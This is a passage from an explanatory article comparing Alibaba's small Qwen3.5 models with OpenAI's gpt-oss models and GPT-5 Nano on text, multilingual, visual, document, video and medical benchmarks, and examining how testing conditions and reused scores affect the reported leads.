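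*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's own Qwen team, sets tasks such as writing a minute-by-minute itinerary with a total cost. The model has to look up trains, hotels and opening hours, and a single mistake, such as planning a museum visit on a day it is closed, fails the whole plan. GPT-5.2 with high effort met most of the conditions in the travel tasks, but only 35.0% of its plans were fully correct. It had the best overall score, 44.6%, while o4-mini got 12.4%. The researchers didn't test gpt-oss-120B. OpenAI found it close to o4-mini on coding and tool use, so it might well score below Qwen3.5-9B's 18.0, but this is only a guess.

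NVIDIA lists gpt-oss-120B at 61.0 on TAU2-Bench, the average of 49.2 for airline tasks, 67.8 for retail and 66.0 for telecoms. The airline and retail scores are identical to the ones OpenAI published for the original version of the test, tau-bench, and NVIDIA may have copied them. Only the telecoms score is certain to come from the newer version, because the original had no telecoms tasks.

Scores on this test also vary with the tester. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, Alibaba reports 79.5 and NVIDIA's page lists 74.5. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a later NVIDIA report, gives the model scores on the test's three parts that average 68.7. The 18-point gap between the 9B's 79.1 and NVIDIA's 61.0 for gpt-oss-120B is larger than this 11-point spread, so the 9B may well be better at customer service tasks. A fair comparison would need one tester to run both models on the same version of the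 test.

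## Is it better in languages other than English?

Qwen3.5-9B is clearly better than gpt-oss-120B at Chinese exam questions, leading by 12.0 points. On the eight tests that cover many languages, the two models are close. In Alibaba's table, the 9B leads on five by 1.6 to 4.8 points, and gpt-oss-120B leads on three by 0.3 to 1.8. One of the 9B's leads, on MMMLU, disappears if OpenAI's own score for gpt-oss-120B replaces the one in the table.

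| Test | What the model has to do | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-120B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | answer Chinese school, university and professional exam questions | 88.2 | 76.2 | +12.0 |
| MMMLU | answer MMLU questions translated into 14 languages | 81.2 | 78.2 | +3.0 |
| MMLU-ProX | answer MMLU-Pro questions in 29 languages | 76.3 | 74.5 | +1.8 |
| NOVA-63 | answer academic questions in several languages | 55.9 | 51.1 | +4.8 |
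| INCLUDE | answer questions from local exams in 44 languages | 75.6 | 74.0 | +1.6 |
| PolyMATH | solve maths problems in several languages | 57.3 | 54.0 | +3.3 |
| Global PIQA | use everyday common sense in many languages | 83.2 | 84.1 | −0.9 |
| WMT24++ | translate, with scores averaged over 55 languages | 72.6 | 74.4 | −1.8 |
| MAXIFE | follow instructions in several languages | 83.4 | 83.7 | −0.3 |

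The 9B beats the smaller gpt-oss-20B on all nine, by margins that run from 3.3 points on MAXIFE to 26.4 on PolyMATH.

### Chinese exams

The 9B has its second-widest lead in the text table on C-Eval, after the long-document test AA-LCR. C-Eval (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) has 13,948 four-option questions in 52 subjects, from middle-school lessons to professional licensing exams.

About a third of the questions are on science, technology and maths. One asks in what ratio to mix an acid of pH 2 with an alkali of pH 13 to get a pH of 11. The answer, 9 to 1, is the same in any country. Other subjects are specific to China, such as its modern history, Mao Zedong Thought and the exams for lawyers and civil servants. A made-up example might ask whether the youngest age at which a man can legally marry is 18, 20, 21 or 22. The answer in China is 22. A model that reads Chinese perfectly but learned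 law from English-language websites would probably choose 18.

Huang and colleagues included such subjects because, they argued, even a flawless translation of an English exam would not show whether a model knows the things that matter to Chinese users.

The lead is too large to be due to chance. Alibaba doesn't state which part of C-Eval it used, but even if it used only the 1,346 validation questions, the 95% confidence interval for the lead would be 9.1 to 14.9 points, assuming the two models' results are uncorrelated.

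The most likely explanation is the training data. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on a "mostly English" dataset. Qwen describes its data for Qwen3.5 as having "enriched Chinese/English, multilingual" material, along with science and reasoning. The difference in the amount of Chinese text is probably large, but neither company has published the share of each language.

gpt-oss-120B doesn't seem to have much trouble reading Chinese. On MMMLU, OpenAI measured it at 83.6% in Chinese with high reasoning effort, slightly above its 83.0% in German and its 81.3% average over all 14 languages. In English, the two models are level on MMLU-Redux. The 9B pulls far ahead only when the questions come from Chinese exams, which suggests that gpt-oss-120B lacks some of the knowledge those exams require. Scores by subject would test this explanation, because the gap should be wider in law and history than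 in chemistry, but Alibaba published only the total.

American models don't generally have this weakness. Qwen's table for its 397-billion-parameter model lists C-Eval scores of 93.4 for Google's Gemini-3 Pro, 92.2 for Claude 4.5 Opus and 90.5 for GPT-5.2, compared with 93.0 for its own model. When Huang and colleagues published C-Eval, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best score, 66.4%, and the Chinese-made models they tested were well behind.

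Leakage could also account for part of the 9B's lead. Huang and colleagues tried to prevent it by using mock exams and small local exams, mostly from PDF and Word files, and by keeping the answers to the main test set private. But the original files were on the internet, and a developer that gathers more Chinese text is more likely to pick them up.

A high score on Chinese exams is poor evidence about other languages. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) is a better guide because it uses locally written exam questions in 44 languages from 52 countries. The 9B leads gpt-oss-120B by only 1.6 points on it. That lead should be wide here too if the 9B knew more about most non-English-speaking countries.

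### Two sets of MMMLU scores

MMMLU is OpenAI's own translation of MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects from maths to law, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI tackles global language divide with massive multilingual AI dataset release*. Professional translators put the questions into languages including Spanish, Chinese, Swahili and Yoruba, the last two of which have less text for developers to train on.

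OpenAI published MMMLU scores for both gpt-oss models at each level of reasoning effort. Alibaba's figures match none of them:

| Source of the gpt-oss score | gpt-oss-120B | Lead of the 9B (81.2) | gpt-oss-20B | Lead of the 9B (81.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, low effort | 74.1 | +7.1 | 67.0 | +14.2 |
| OpenAI, medium effort | 79.3 | +1.9 | 73.5 | +7.7 |
| OpenAI, high effort | 81.3 | −0.1 | 75.7 | +5.5 |
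| Alibaba's table | 78.2 | +3.0 | 69.7 | +11.5 |

With OpenAI's high-effort scores, the 9B ties gpt-oss-120B instead of leading it by three points, and its lead over gpt-oss-20B shrinks by more than half. VentureBeat reported the 9B's lead on this test without mentioning OpenAI's higher figure.

Chance can't explain the mismatch, because MMMLU has thousands of questions in each language. Lower reasoning effort might explain it, since both of Alibaba's figures fall between OpenAI's low and medium scores. But on GPQA Diamond, Alibaba's figures for the two gpt-oss models are identical to OpenAI's high-effort ones, so that explanation would mean Alibaba treated the two tests differently.

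The marking program could also have lowered the score if it recognised fewer translations of the word "Answer" than OpenAI's, because it would have marked some correct replies wrong. Other possible causes are a length limit that cut the model off before it reached its answer, a different prompt, or a mistake in the chat format that OpenAI says the gpt-oss models need to perform at their best. Alibaba's notes don't cover MMMLU, so there is no way to tell which of these happened, if any.

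The comparison is still unfair with OpenAI's figure, because each company tested its own model and could choose conditions that suited it. But if the aim is to compare each model at its best, the tie is a better estimate than the three-point lead.

An average over 14 languages can also hide big differences between them. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120B scores 85.9% in Spanish, 72.3% in Swahili, 62.4% in Yoruba and at least 80.9% in each of the others. Going from low to high effort helps most where the model is weakest, adding 12.7 points in Yoruba and 5.3 in Spanish. Alibaba published no scores by language for the 9B, so the smaller model could be well ahead of gpt-oss-120B in some languages and well behind in others.

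### How far to trust the other leads

OpenAI published no scores for the other multilingual tests in Alibaba's table. If the problem with MMMLU also lowered gpt-oss-120B's scores on those tests by the same three points, correcting for it would turn the 9B's leads on MMLU-ProX and INCLUDE into small deficits. The 9B would still lead on NOVA-63, where it is 4.8 points ahead in the table, and on C-Eval.

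NVIDIA lists a second MMLU-ProX score for gpt-oss-120B, 76.6. Alibaba's table gives 74.5 for that model and 76.3 for the 9B. But NVIDIA's version of the test may be easier, because NVIDIA lists Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at 85.1, slightly above the 84.7 that Alibaba reports for its much larger 397-billion-parameter model. The difference could come from the choice of languages, since Alibaba averages over 29 and NVIDIA's page doesn't give a number.

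Something other than skill at maths must be affecting PolyMATH scores. gpt-oss-20B scores 30.9, which is 23.1 points below gpt-oss-120B, although it is only 8.2 points behind on the November HMMT. In Qwen's table for its largest model, GPT-5.2 solves every problem in that contest but scores 62.5 on PolyMATH, only five points above the 9B. The language of the problems might be the cause, but models that can solve the hardest contest problems in English can usually cope with translated ones. Until someone explains these results, the 9B's 3.3-point lead on PolyMATH is weak evidence that it is better at maths in other languages.

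### Knowing facts and writing well

C-Eval, MMMLU, MMLU-ProX and INCLUDE are multiple-choice tests, so a model can get full marks without writing a sentence in the language being tested. They are useful for someone who wants a model to answer questions about Indian law, for example, but they don't show whether it can write a clear letter in Hindi.

MMMLU isn't a very good test of local knowledge either, because its questions come from an American exam. According to *Global MMLU*, a study of translated versions of MMLU, leading models do well on MMLU mainly by learning Western-centric concepts, and their ranking changes when they are scored only on the culturally sensitive questions.

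*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) examined the errors that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B made on INCLUDE. In Bengali and Chinese, more than 96% of them came from missing factual knowledge rather than from misunderstanding the question. The paper also found that the reasoning of several models was almost always in English, whatever the language of the question.

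They then compared test scores with ratings from LMArena, a site where people judge models' replies to their own requests. Across six versions of three large open-weight models, INCLUDE scores had a correlation of 0.83 with scores on the English test MMLU-Pro, but −0.26 with users' ratings. With only six versions, −0.26 can't be distinguished from zero, so it doesn't show that models with higher INCLUDE scores write worse. But the 9B's 1.6-point lead on INCLUDE is little help in predicting which model people would prefer to use in their own language.

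A newer version of INCLUDE separates language from knowledge more directly. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, put together more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages and gave models each question twice, once in the original language and once in English. They also sorted the questions by how much the answer depends on a place. They didn't test the 9B or either gpt-oss model, but they did test a larger relative, Qwen3.5-27B:

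| Kind of question | Original language | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere, such as physics | 64.0 | 68.8 |
| Answer varies by country, such as speed limits | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| Well-known facts about a place | 66.9 | 73.3 |
| Facts found mostly in local sources | 43.0 | 41.6 |

On questions with the same answer everywhere, the 27B scores 4.8 points lower when it has to work in the original language instead of English, which is roughly the effect of its weaker language skills. On facts found mostly in local sources, translation into English makes little difference. The model gets most of those questions wrong either way, so better language skills wouldn't help. Its overall score in the original languages is 58.3%, about the same as the 58.6% of Qwen3-32B, an older Alibaba model of similar size. The 9B has a third as many parameters for storing local facts, so it probably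 does no better.

WMT24++ is the best test of writing in Alibaba's table, because the model has to write a whole translation, which another model, XCOMET-XXL, then rates. Alibaba used a harder subset of the texts, so its scores aren't comparable with those from other versions of the test. gpt-oss-120B leads Qwen3.5-9B by 1.8 points, but it is hard to know whether a reader would notice the difference.

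NVIDIA's results also suggest that gpt-oss-120B is a strong translator. It scored 88.9 on translation from English into other languages, while Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which is far larger than the 9B, scored 87.8. Training on mostly English text seems to have hurt gpt-oss-120B's knowledge of China more than its ability to translate.

MAXIFE also requires some writing, and Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-120B score almost the same on it. Alibaba's table therefore contains no evidence that the 9B writes better than gpt-oss-120B in languages other than English, and a slight hint that it translates less well.

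### Less widely used languages

Qwen3.5 supports 201 languages and dialects, up from 119 in the previous generation. Its vocabulary, the list of tokens the model can use, also grew from about 150,000 to 250,000. A larger vocabulary often lets a model write the same text in fewer tokens, and Qwen estimates the efficiency gain at 10–60% for most languages. gpt-oss-120B's vocabulary has about 201,000 tokens, so Qwen3.5-9B's advantage over it in vocabulary size is modest.

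Support for a language can mean very different things. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a paper on adapting models to African languages, offers only a guess that Qwen's additions included more of those languages. It found that Qwen3.5-4B produced better translations than the older Qwen3-4B. It also found that wide training in other languages was almost no help with an African language that a model had not seen, whereas a modest amount of text in that language helped a lot.

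Skorobogat and colleagues measured how sharply quality can fall by having models translate English passages through one or more other languages and back into English, then scoring how much of the meaning survived. A score below 80 means that a person should check the translation. Leading open-weight models scored above 88 when the passages went through widely used languages and below 50 when they went through languages with little training text. Anyone planning to use either model in a language like Yoruba would learn more from trying this test on a few pages of their own text than from the averages in Alibaba's table.

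## Does it beat GPT-5 Nano on images, documents and video?

Qwen3.5-9B scores higher than GPT-5 Nano on all 36 shared tests in Alibaba's visual table, and half of its leads are wider than 13 points. OpenAI has published its own GPT-5 Nano scores for five of those tests. With those scores, the 9B's lead is smaller on four of the five, but it still leads on all of them. Alibaba didn't compare the two models on text, but OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison, in which the 9B is ahead in science and customer service and level on MultiChallenge.

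| Test | What the model has to do | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5 Nano | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | answer college exam questions with pictures | 78.4 | 75.8 | 2.6 |
| MMMU-Pro | answer a harder version of MMMU | 70.1 | 57.2 | 12.9 |
| MathVision | solve contest maths problems with diagrams | 78.9 | 62.2 | 16.7 |
| RealWorldQA | answer questions about everyday scenes | 80.3 | 71.8 | 8.5 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 | turn images of pages into text, tables and formulas | 87.7 | 55.9 | 31.8 |
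| CharXiv | reason about charts from scientific papers | 73.0 | 50.1 | 22.9 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | answer questions about long PDF files | 57.7 | 31.8 | 25.9 |
| OCRBench | read text in images | 89.2 | 75.3 | 13.9 |
| CountBench | count objects in a picture | 97.2 | 80.0 | 17.2 |
| ERQA | reason about scenes as a robot would have to | 55.5 | 45.8 | 9.7 |
| RefSpatialBench | point to the place that a sentence describes | 58.5 | 12.6 | 45.9 |
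| VideoMME, no subtitles | answer questions about videos | 78.4 | 66.2 | 12.2 |
| VideoMMMU | answer questions about educational videos | 78.9 | 63.0 | 15.9 |
| MMVU | answer expert-level questions about videos | 67.8 | 63.1 | 4.7 |
| SLAKE | answer questions about medical scans | 79.0 | 57.0 | 22.0 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | answer specialist medical questions with images | 49.9 | 26.7 | 23.2 |

The 9B leads by an average of about 21 points on the document, spatial and medical tests. Its average lead is 11 to 12 points on video and on visual maths and puzzles, and 9 on general questions about pictures. Only five of the 36 leads are under eight points.

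### Images and visual maths

Qwen3.5-9B's narrowest lead is 2.0 points, on ZEROBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles where it scores 3.0 and GPT-5 Nano scores 1.0. The full-size GPT-5 scores only 2 in Alibaba's tests, so ZEROBench scores are too low to distinguish these models.

The 9B's next narrowest lead is 2.6 points, on MMMU. MMMU's questions come from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, and the pictures include charts, maps and chemical structures. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test made from the same questions, the lead grows to 12.9 points.

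*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) aims to fix a flaw in MMMU that let models answer some of the questions without seeing the picture. One question showed a virus infecting a bacterium and asked for labels for the five stages. A text-only model replied that it couldn't see the image, but it picked the option that listed the stages in their usual order and got it right.

The researchers gave the questions without the pictures to four text-only models, ten times each, and removed those that at least three of the models usually got right. They took 1,800 of the remaining questions, dropped another 70 after checking them by hand, and raised the number of options from four to ten. They also made a second copy of each question as a screenshot or photo, so the model has to read the question from the image. A model's score is its average over the two versions. Guessing gets about 13%, and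 the researchers estimated that human experts would get between 73% and 85%. The 9B's 70.1% is just below that range.

GPT-5 Nano scores 18.6 points lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU, while Qwen3.5-9B scores 8.3 points lower. GPT-5 Nano may have gained more on MMMU from clues in the text, or it may be worse at reading questions from screenshots. Alibaba didn't publish separate scores for MMMU-Pro's standard and screenshot versions, which would help show which explanation is right.

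MathVision consists of contest problems that depend on a diagram. Qwen's sample code includes a problem in this style. Four circles are centred at the corners of a square, with two large ones at opposite corners and two small ones at the others. The large circles touch each other and the small ones. The task is to find the ratio of the large radius to the small radius.

The square's side is one big radius plus one little radius, and its diagonal is two big radii. A square's diagonal is √2 times its side, so the big radius is (1 + √2) times the little one, or about 2.41 times. One of the wrong options is 2.5, which would mislead a model that only judged the sizes by eye.

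The 9B leads by 16.7 points on MathVision, even though Alibaba used one fixed prompt for its own model and reported the better of two runs for the others. It also leads by 27.0 points on VlmsAreBlind, which asks simple questions about shapes, such as how many times two lines cross. GPT-5 Nano gets a third of the test's questions wrong, so its weakness on visual tests seems to come partly from misperceiving images, not just from poor reasoning.

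### Pages, charts and long documents

The document tests measure three different skills: copying out a page, reasoning about a single chart, and finding answers in a long file.

OmniDocBench tests how well a model can copy the contents of a page from an image into Markdown, a simple text format that can hold headings, tables and formulas. The original version (Ouyang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) has 981 pages of nine types, including textbooks, exam papers, handwritten notes and densely printed newspapers. Alibaba used version 1.5, which has 1,355 pages.

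A program splits the model's output into plain text, tables and formulas, and compares each part with a reference copy. For plain text it uses edit distance, which is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or changed to turn one version into the other, divided by the passage's length. If a 1,000-character passage needs 80 changes, the distance is 0.08 and the text score is 92. The program also merges and splits paragraphs to find the best match, so a model doesn't lose marks for placing line breaks differently.

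The same table or formula can be written correctly in code in many ways, so edit distance can penalize correct answers. The benchmark instead compares the structure and contents of tables, and how formulas look when typeset. The overall score in version 1.5 is the average of the text, table and formula scores.

The 9B's 31.8-point lead here is its second widest on any of the 36 tests, but an outside test puts it at less than half that. Nanonets' *OmniDocBench*, a ranking from a company with document-reading models of its own, lists the 9B at 76.7 and GPT-5 Nano at 63.4, a lead of 13.3 points:

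| Part of the score | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5 Nano | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 74.7 | 68.1 | 6.6 |
| Tables | 73.9 | 61.2 | 12.7 |
| Formulas | 81.4 | 61.0 | 20.4 |
| Overall, Nanonets | 76.7 | 63.4 | 13.3 |
| Overall, Alibaba | 87.7 | 55.9 | 31.8 |

In Nanonets' ranking, the 9B scores 11.0 points lower than in Alibaba's figures, and GPT-5 Nano scores 7.5 points higher. Nanonets has an interest in how its own models rank (they are second and third), but no obvious reason to favour either of these two. The advantage is large for formulas but modest for plain text, so someone scanning ordinary letters would notice less difference than someone scanning physics papers. GPT-5 mini beats the 9B in the same ranking, with a score of 82.5.

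Scores on this benchmark can depend heavily on the settings. On the English pages of the original version, Alibaba measured an error rate of 0.356 for the full-size GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 0.174 with minimal effort. More reasoning shouldn't double a model's errors in copying a page, so some of the errors at high effort probably come from the format or length of its replies.

CharXiv tests reasoning about a single chart. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) built it from 2,323 charts in scientific preprints. Alibaba's table uses only the harder of CharXiv's two kinds of question, which requires comparing or estimating values and not just reading a label. A question might ask which of four curves falls fastest between two points on the axis. Each answer is a short phrase or a number, and GPT-4o decides whether it is correct. People got 80.5% right, not far above the 9B's 73.0%. GPT-4o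 itself got 47.1%, the best score among the 24 models the researchers tested.

Wang and colleagues created the benchmark because they distrusted older chart tests, on which open-weight models often beat commercial ones. When they rewrote the questions but kept the charts, one open-weight model's score fell from 63.2% to 28.7%, while the commercial models' scores changed little. They suspected that the open-weight models had trained on material too similar to the tests.

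The 9B could have a similar weakness. CharXiv doesn't rule this out, because the answers to 1,000 of its charts were public in 2024, well before Alibaba released the model.

MMLongBench-Doc is the closest of the three to ordinary office work. For *MMLONGBENCH-DOC*, Ma, Zang and colleagues wrote or revised 1,082 questions about 135 PDF files averaging 47.5 pages. The model receives every page as an image. A third of the questions need information from more than one page, and a fifth have no answer in the document, which tests whether the model will make one up.

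Suppose the document is a bus company's 40-page annual report, and the question is how much the busiest route cost per passenger. The model has to:

1. find the bar chart on page 12 that shows passengers by route
2. see that route 7 has the tallest bar, at 2.4 million passengers
3. find the table of costs on page 31 and read €6.0 million in the row for route 7
4. divide the cost by the number of passengers to get €2.50.

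A model gets no credit if it reads the wrong row or uses a similar chart on page 9 that shows the previous year's passengers. If the question were about the company's ferries and the report never mentioned ferries, the only correct reply would be that the document doesn't give the answer.

The 9B scores 57.7% on this test and GPT-5 Nano scores 31.8%. GPT-5 Nano's score is poor, since a model that called every question unanswerable would get 20.6%. The 9B's score is good even compared with much larger models. Alibaba measured the full-size GPT-5 at 51.5%, and the best of the 19 models on OpenIXCLab's *MMLongBench-Doc Leaderboard* has 456 billion parameters and scores 61.9%.

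### Spatial, video and medical tests

Qwen3.5-9B's widest lead in the table, 45.9 points, is on RefSpatialBench, but it is a poor guide to the two models' general ability. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on the company's previous family of vision models, gives GPT-5 mini only 9.0 on this test, less than GPT-5 Nano's 12.6, and the full-size GPT-5 only 23.8. The test probably measures a specialised skill, since a larger model scores below a smaller one from the same family. Alibaba trained the Qwen3-VL models to point to exact places in images and to judge relative positions, and it credits that training for their spatial scores. OpenAI may not have trained its models to do this.

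CountBench and ERQA are closer to what most people would expect from a spatial test. On CountBench, the 9B counts objects correctly 97.2% of the time, compared with 80.0% for GPT-5 Nano. On ERQA, it leads by 9.7 points.

On video, the 9B leads by 12 to 16 points on four of the five shared tests and by 4.7 on MMVU. But models process video as a series of still frames, and the two probably weren't given the same number. In the tests for the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, Alibaba gave GPT-5 at most 256 frames per video and its own models up to 2,048. It attributed this to limited resources and limits on the rival companies' services, and acknowledged that it couldn't guarantee full fairness.

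At two frames per second, Alibaba's usual rate, 256 frames cover just over two minutes. Spread over an hour-long video, 256 frames is one every 14 seconds, a gap long enough to miss a whole slide in a lecture, while 2,048 is one about every two seconds. Four of GPT-5 Nano's five video scores in the 9B's table are identical to those in the earlier report, so the 256-frame limit presumably applies to them. Qwen doesn't state a limit for the 9B. Part of the 9B's lead may come from being given more frames, especially on MLVU, where the videos are long and it leads by 15.2 points.

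The 9B leads GPT-5 Nano by 20 to 23 points on the three medical tests. OpenAI has not published GPT-5 Nano scores for any of them, so Alibaba's figures can't be checked against OpenAI's. The 9B still gets half the questions on MedXpertQA-MM wrong, far too many to rely on it for a diagnosis.

### OpenAI's own scores for GPT-5 Nano

OpenAI published GPT-5 Nano scores, all with high reasoning effort, for five of the 36 tests:

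| Test | GPT-5 Nano, from Alibaba | GPT-5 Nano, from OpenAI | Lead of the 9B, Alibaba's figure | Lead of the 9B, OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 75.8 | 75.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| MMMU-Pro | 57.2 | 62.6 | 12.9 | 7.5 |
| CharXiv | 50.1 | 62.7 | 22.9 | 10.3 |
| VideoMMMU | 63.0 | 66.8 | 15.9 | 12.1 |
| ERQA | 45.8 | 50.1 | 9.7 | 5.4 |

The reduced lead on MMMU-Pro, a test that Artificial Analysis has also run on the small Qwen3.5 models, is too large to be luck. With 1,730 different questions, the 95% range for a 7.5-point lead is 4.4 to 10.6 points, even if the two models' results are uncorrelated.

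Lower reasoning effort doesn't seem to explain the mismatch between the two companies' figures for GPT-5 Nano. Of the 36 GPT-5 Nano scores in the 9B's table, 24, including all five above, are identical to the high-effort scores in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, and Alibaba seems to have reused them. Both companies therefore appear to have tested the model at its best setting. Alibaba measured it on MathVision at 62.2 with high effort and 33.2 with minimal, so a developer who leaves it on the default, medium, may get lower scores than either company reported.

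Tools probably explain much of the 12.6-point mismatch on CharXiv. OpenAI let GPT-5 Nano write and run Python code, which a model can use to enlarge part of a chart or measure it. On TIR-Bench, a test of reasoning with images, a code-running tool raises the 9B's score from 31.9 to 45.6. Qwen marks tool-assisted scores on three tests, and CharXiv isn't one of them, so the 9B probably worked without the tool there. If so, the 9B leads by 10.3 points without a tool that GPT-5 Nano had, and its lead would be wider on equal terms.

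The mismatch on VideoMMMU might come from how the answers were marked, since Alibaba used a language model to judge them after finding that marking them with a program wasn't accurate enough. The frame limit doesn't explain the mismatch, because OpenAI also used at most 256 frames.

That leaves MMMU-Pro and ERQA, where neither company mentions tools. OpenAI averaged the two versions of MMMU-Pro, as its creators intended. Qwen doesn't say whether it did the same. If it used only the screenshot version, on which most models score lower, that would lower GPT-5 Nano's score, but probably the 9B's too.

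Alibaba's scores for GPT-5 mini are also lower than OpenAI's, by 2.6 points on MMMU, 6.8 on MMMU-Pro, 6.9 on CharXiv and 8.9 on ERQA. For the full-size GPT-5, Alibaba copied OpenAI's scores on all of these tests. So the way Alibaba ran the smaller models may have lowered their scores, perhaps because of the prompt or the size of the images.

Another developer's results suggest that this didn't happen on every test. *InternVL3.5* (2025), a paper on a rival family of vision models, gives GPT-5 Nano 72.6 on MMMU, 59.7 on MathVision and 73.1 on MathVista, a test of maths with pictures. Alibaba's figures for GPT-5 Nano are higher on the first two and only 1.6 points lower on the third.

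Few of the results would change even if Alibaba's GPT-5 Nano scores were too low across all the tests. Leaving out CharXiv, where OpenAI used a tool, the largest mismatch in the table is 5.4 points. If Alibaba's GPT-5 Nano scores were 5.4 points too low on all of the other 31 tests, the 9B would still lead on 28 of them. It would lose its lead only on ZEROBench, MMVU and SimpleVQA, a test of factual questions about pictures.

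### The missing text comparison

Alibaba's text table has no column for GPT-5 Nano, but OpenAI's launch figures cover four of the same tests:

| Test | Qwen3.5-9B, from Alibaba | GPT-5 Nano, from OpenAI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 81.7 | 71.2 | +10.5 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 83.2 | 75.6 | +7.6 |
| MultiChallenge | 54.5 | 54.9 | −0.4 |
| TAU2-Bench | 79.1 | 46.3 | +32.8 |

The figures come from two developers, so small differences mean little. Qwen3.5-9B's 10.5-point lead on GPQA Diamond is about 21 questions. Assuming the models' results are uncorrelated, the 95% range for that lead is 2.2 to 18.8 points, so Qwen3.5-9B is probably better at graduate-level science questions. The lead in contest maths is only about two problems, which could be luck.

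The two models are tied on MultiChallenge, but their responses may have been scored by different graders, and a stricter or more lenient grader could easily move either score by a few points.

The widest gap is on TAU2-Bench, the customer service test, where Qwen3.5-9B leads GPT-5 Nano by 32.8 points. GPT-5 Nano's score of 46.3 is the average of the results OpenAI published for airline, retail and telecoms tasks (41.0, 62.3 and 35.5). Alibaba corrected some faults in the airline tasks, so its version of the test differs from OpenAI's, but the two seem to be close. For GPT-5 mini, OpenAI's three scores average 70.8 and Alibaba's figure is 69.8. The difference in versions is therefore unlikely to account for much of Qwen3.5-9B's lead.

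None of these four tests involves writing programs, the 9B's weakest area against the gpt-oss models. OpenAI lists GPT-5 Nano at 54.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 48.4% on a code-editing test called Aider polyglot. Alibaba's table for the 9B includes neither test, so we can't tell from the two companies' figures which model is better at coding.

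## How did the 4B, 2B and 0.8B models score?

Qwen3.5-4B beats GPT-5 Nano on 35 of 36 visual tests and gpt-oss-20B on 14 of 22 text tests, but beats gpt-oss-120B on only six of those 22. The 2B scores below gpt-oss-120B on every text test they share, but beats GPT-5 Nano on 20 of 30 visual tests. The 0.8B beats GPT-5 Nano on six of the same 30. It scores 11.9% on graduate-level science questions, less than half the score expected from guessing.

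| Test | 9B | 4B | 2B | 0.8B | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.5 | 79.1 | 66.5 | 42.3 | 80.8 | 74.8 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.7 | 76.2 | 51.6 | 11.9 | 80.1 | 71.5 | – |
| C-Eval | 88.2 | 85.1 | 73.2 | 50.5 | 76.2 | 71.4 | – |
| IFEval | 91.5 | 89.8 | 78.6 | 44.0 | 88.9 | 88.2 | – |
| AA-LCR | 63.0 | 57.0 | 25.6 | 4.7 | 50.7 | 30.7 | – |
| HMMT February 2025 | 83.2 | 74.0 | 22.9 | – | 90.0 | 76.7 | – |
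| MMMU-Pro | 70.1 | 66.3 | 50.3 | 31.2 | – | – | 57.2 |
| CharXiv | 73.0 | 70.8 | 58.8 | 41.3 | – | – | 50.1 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | 57.7 | 54.2 | 45.4 | 33.6 | – | – | 31.8 |
| OCRBench | 89.2 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 74.5 | – | – | 75.3 |
| SLAKE | 79.0 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 62.6 | – | – | 57.0 |

All the scores come from Alibaba, and the Qwen models' scores are with thinking mode on. Alibaba's table for the 2B and 0.8B has no OpenAI column, so comparing either one with an OpenAI model means combining figures from two model cards. No rival model appears in both sets of tables, so no shared score can confirm that Alibaba ran both sets of tests in the same way. The 2B and 0.8B columns follow copies of the smaller models' cards that users uploaded to Hugging Face. Those cards label the science test just "GPQA", which presumably means the Diamond version.

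### The 4B

The 4B has less than half the parameters of the 9B but scores only 5.1 points lower on average across the 22 text tests. Many of the 9B's 14 leads over gpt-oss-120B were smaller than that, so the 4B keeps only six of them.

| Group in the text table | Tests | 4B higher than gpt-oss-120B | 4B higher than gpt-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and science | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Following instructions | 3 | 2 | 2 |
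| Long documents | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maths and coding | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Languages other than English | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 22 | 6 | 14 |

The six wins over gpt-oss-120B are on C-Eval (by 8.9 points), AA-LCR (6.3), MultiChallenge (3.7), NOVA-63 (3.2), LongBench v2 (1.8) and IFEval (0.9). Only the lead on C-Eval, the Chinese exam test, is clearly too large to be due to chance. The lead is about six questions on AA-LCR, nine out of 503 on LongBench v2, and five out of 541 on IFEval.

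gpt-oss-20B is a closer match. It has five times as many parameters as the 4B, but it uses 3.6 billion of them for each token, slightly fewer than the 4B does. The 4B's widest lead over it is 26.3 points on AA-LCR, which is significant even with only 100 questions. Its 4.7-point lead on GPQA Diamond is about nine questions and could be luck. OpenAI's own figure for gpt-oss-20B on MMMLU, the translated general-knowledge test, would cut the 4B's lead there from 6.4 points to 0.4.

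The 4B is clearly worse than gpt-oss-20B at coding, trailing by 18.8 points on LiveCodeBench and 12.2 on OJBench. It also trails on both HMMT contests, but the February gap is less than one problem.

Two other testers got almost the same scores for the 4B as Alibaba did. *First-step Evaluation Report* measured it at 76.1 on GPQA Diamond and 79.4 on MMLU-Pro, both within 0.3 points of Alibaba's figures. It also cites Artificial Analysis's GPQA Diamond score of 77.

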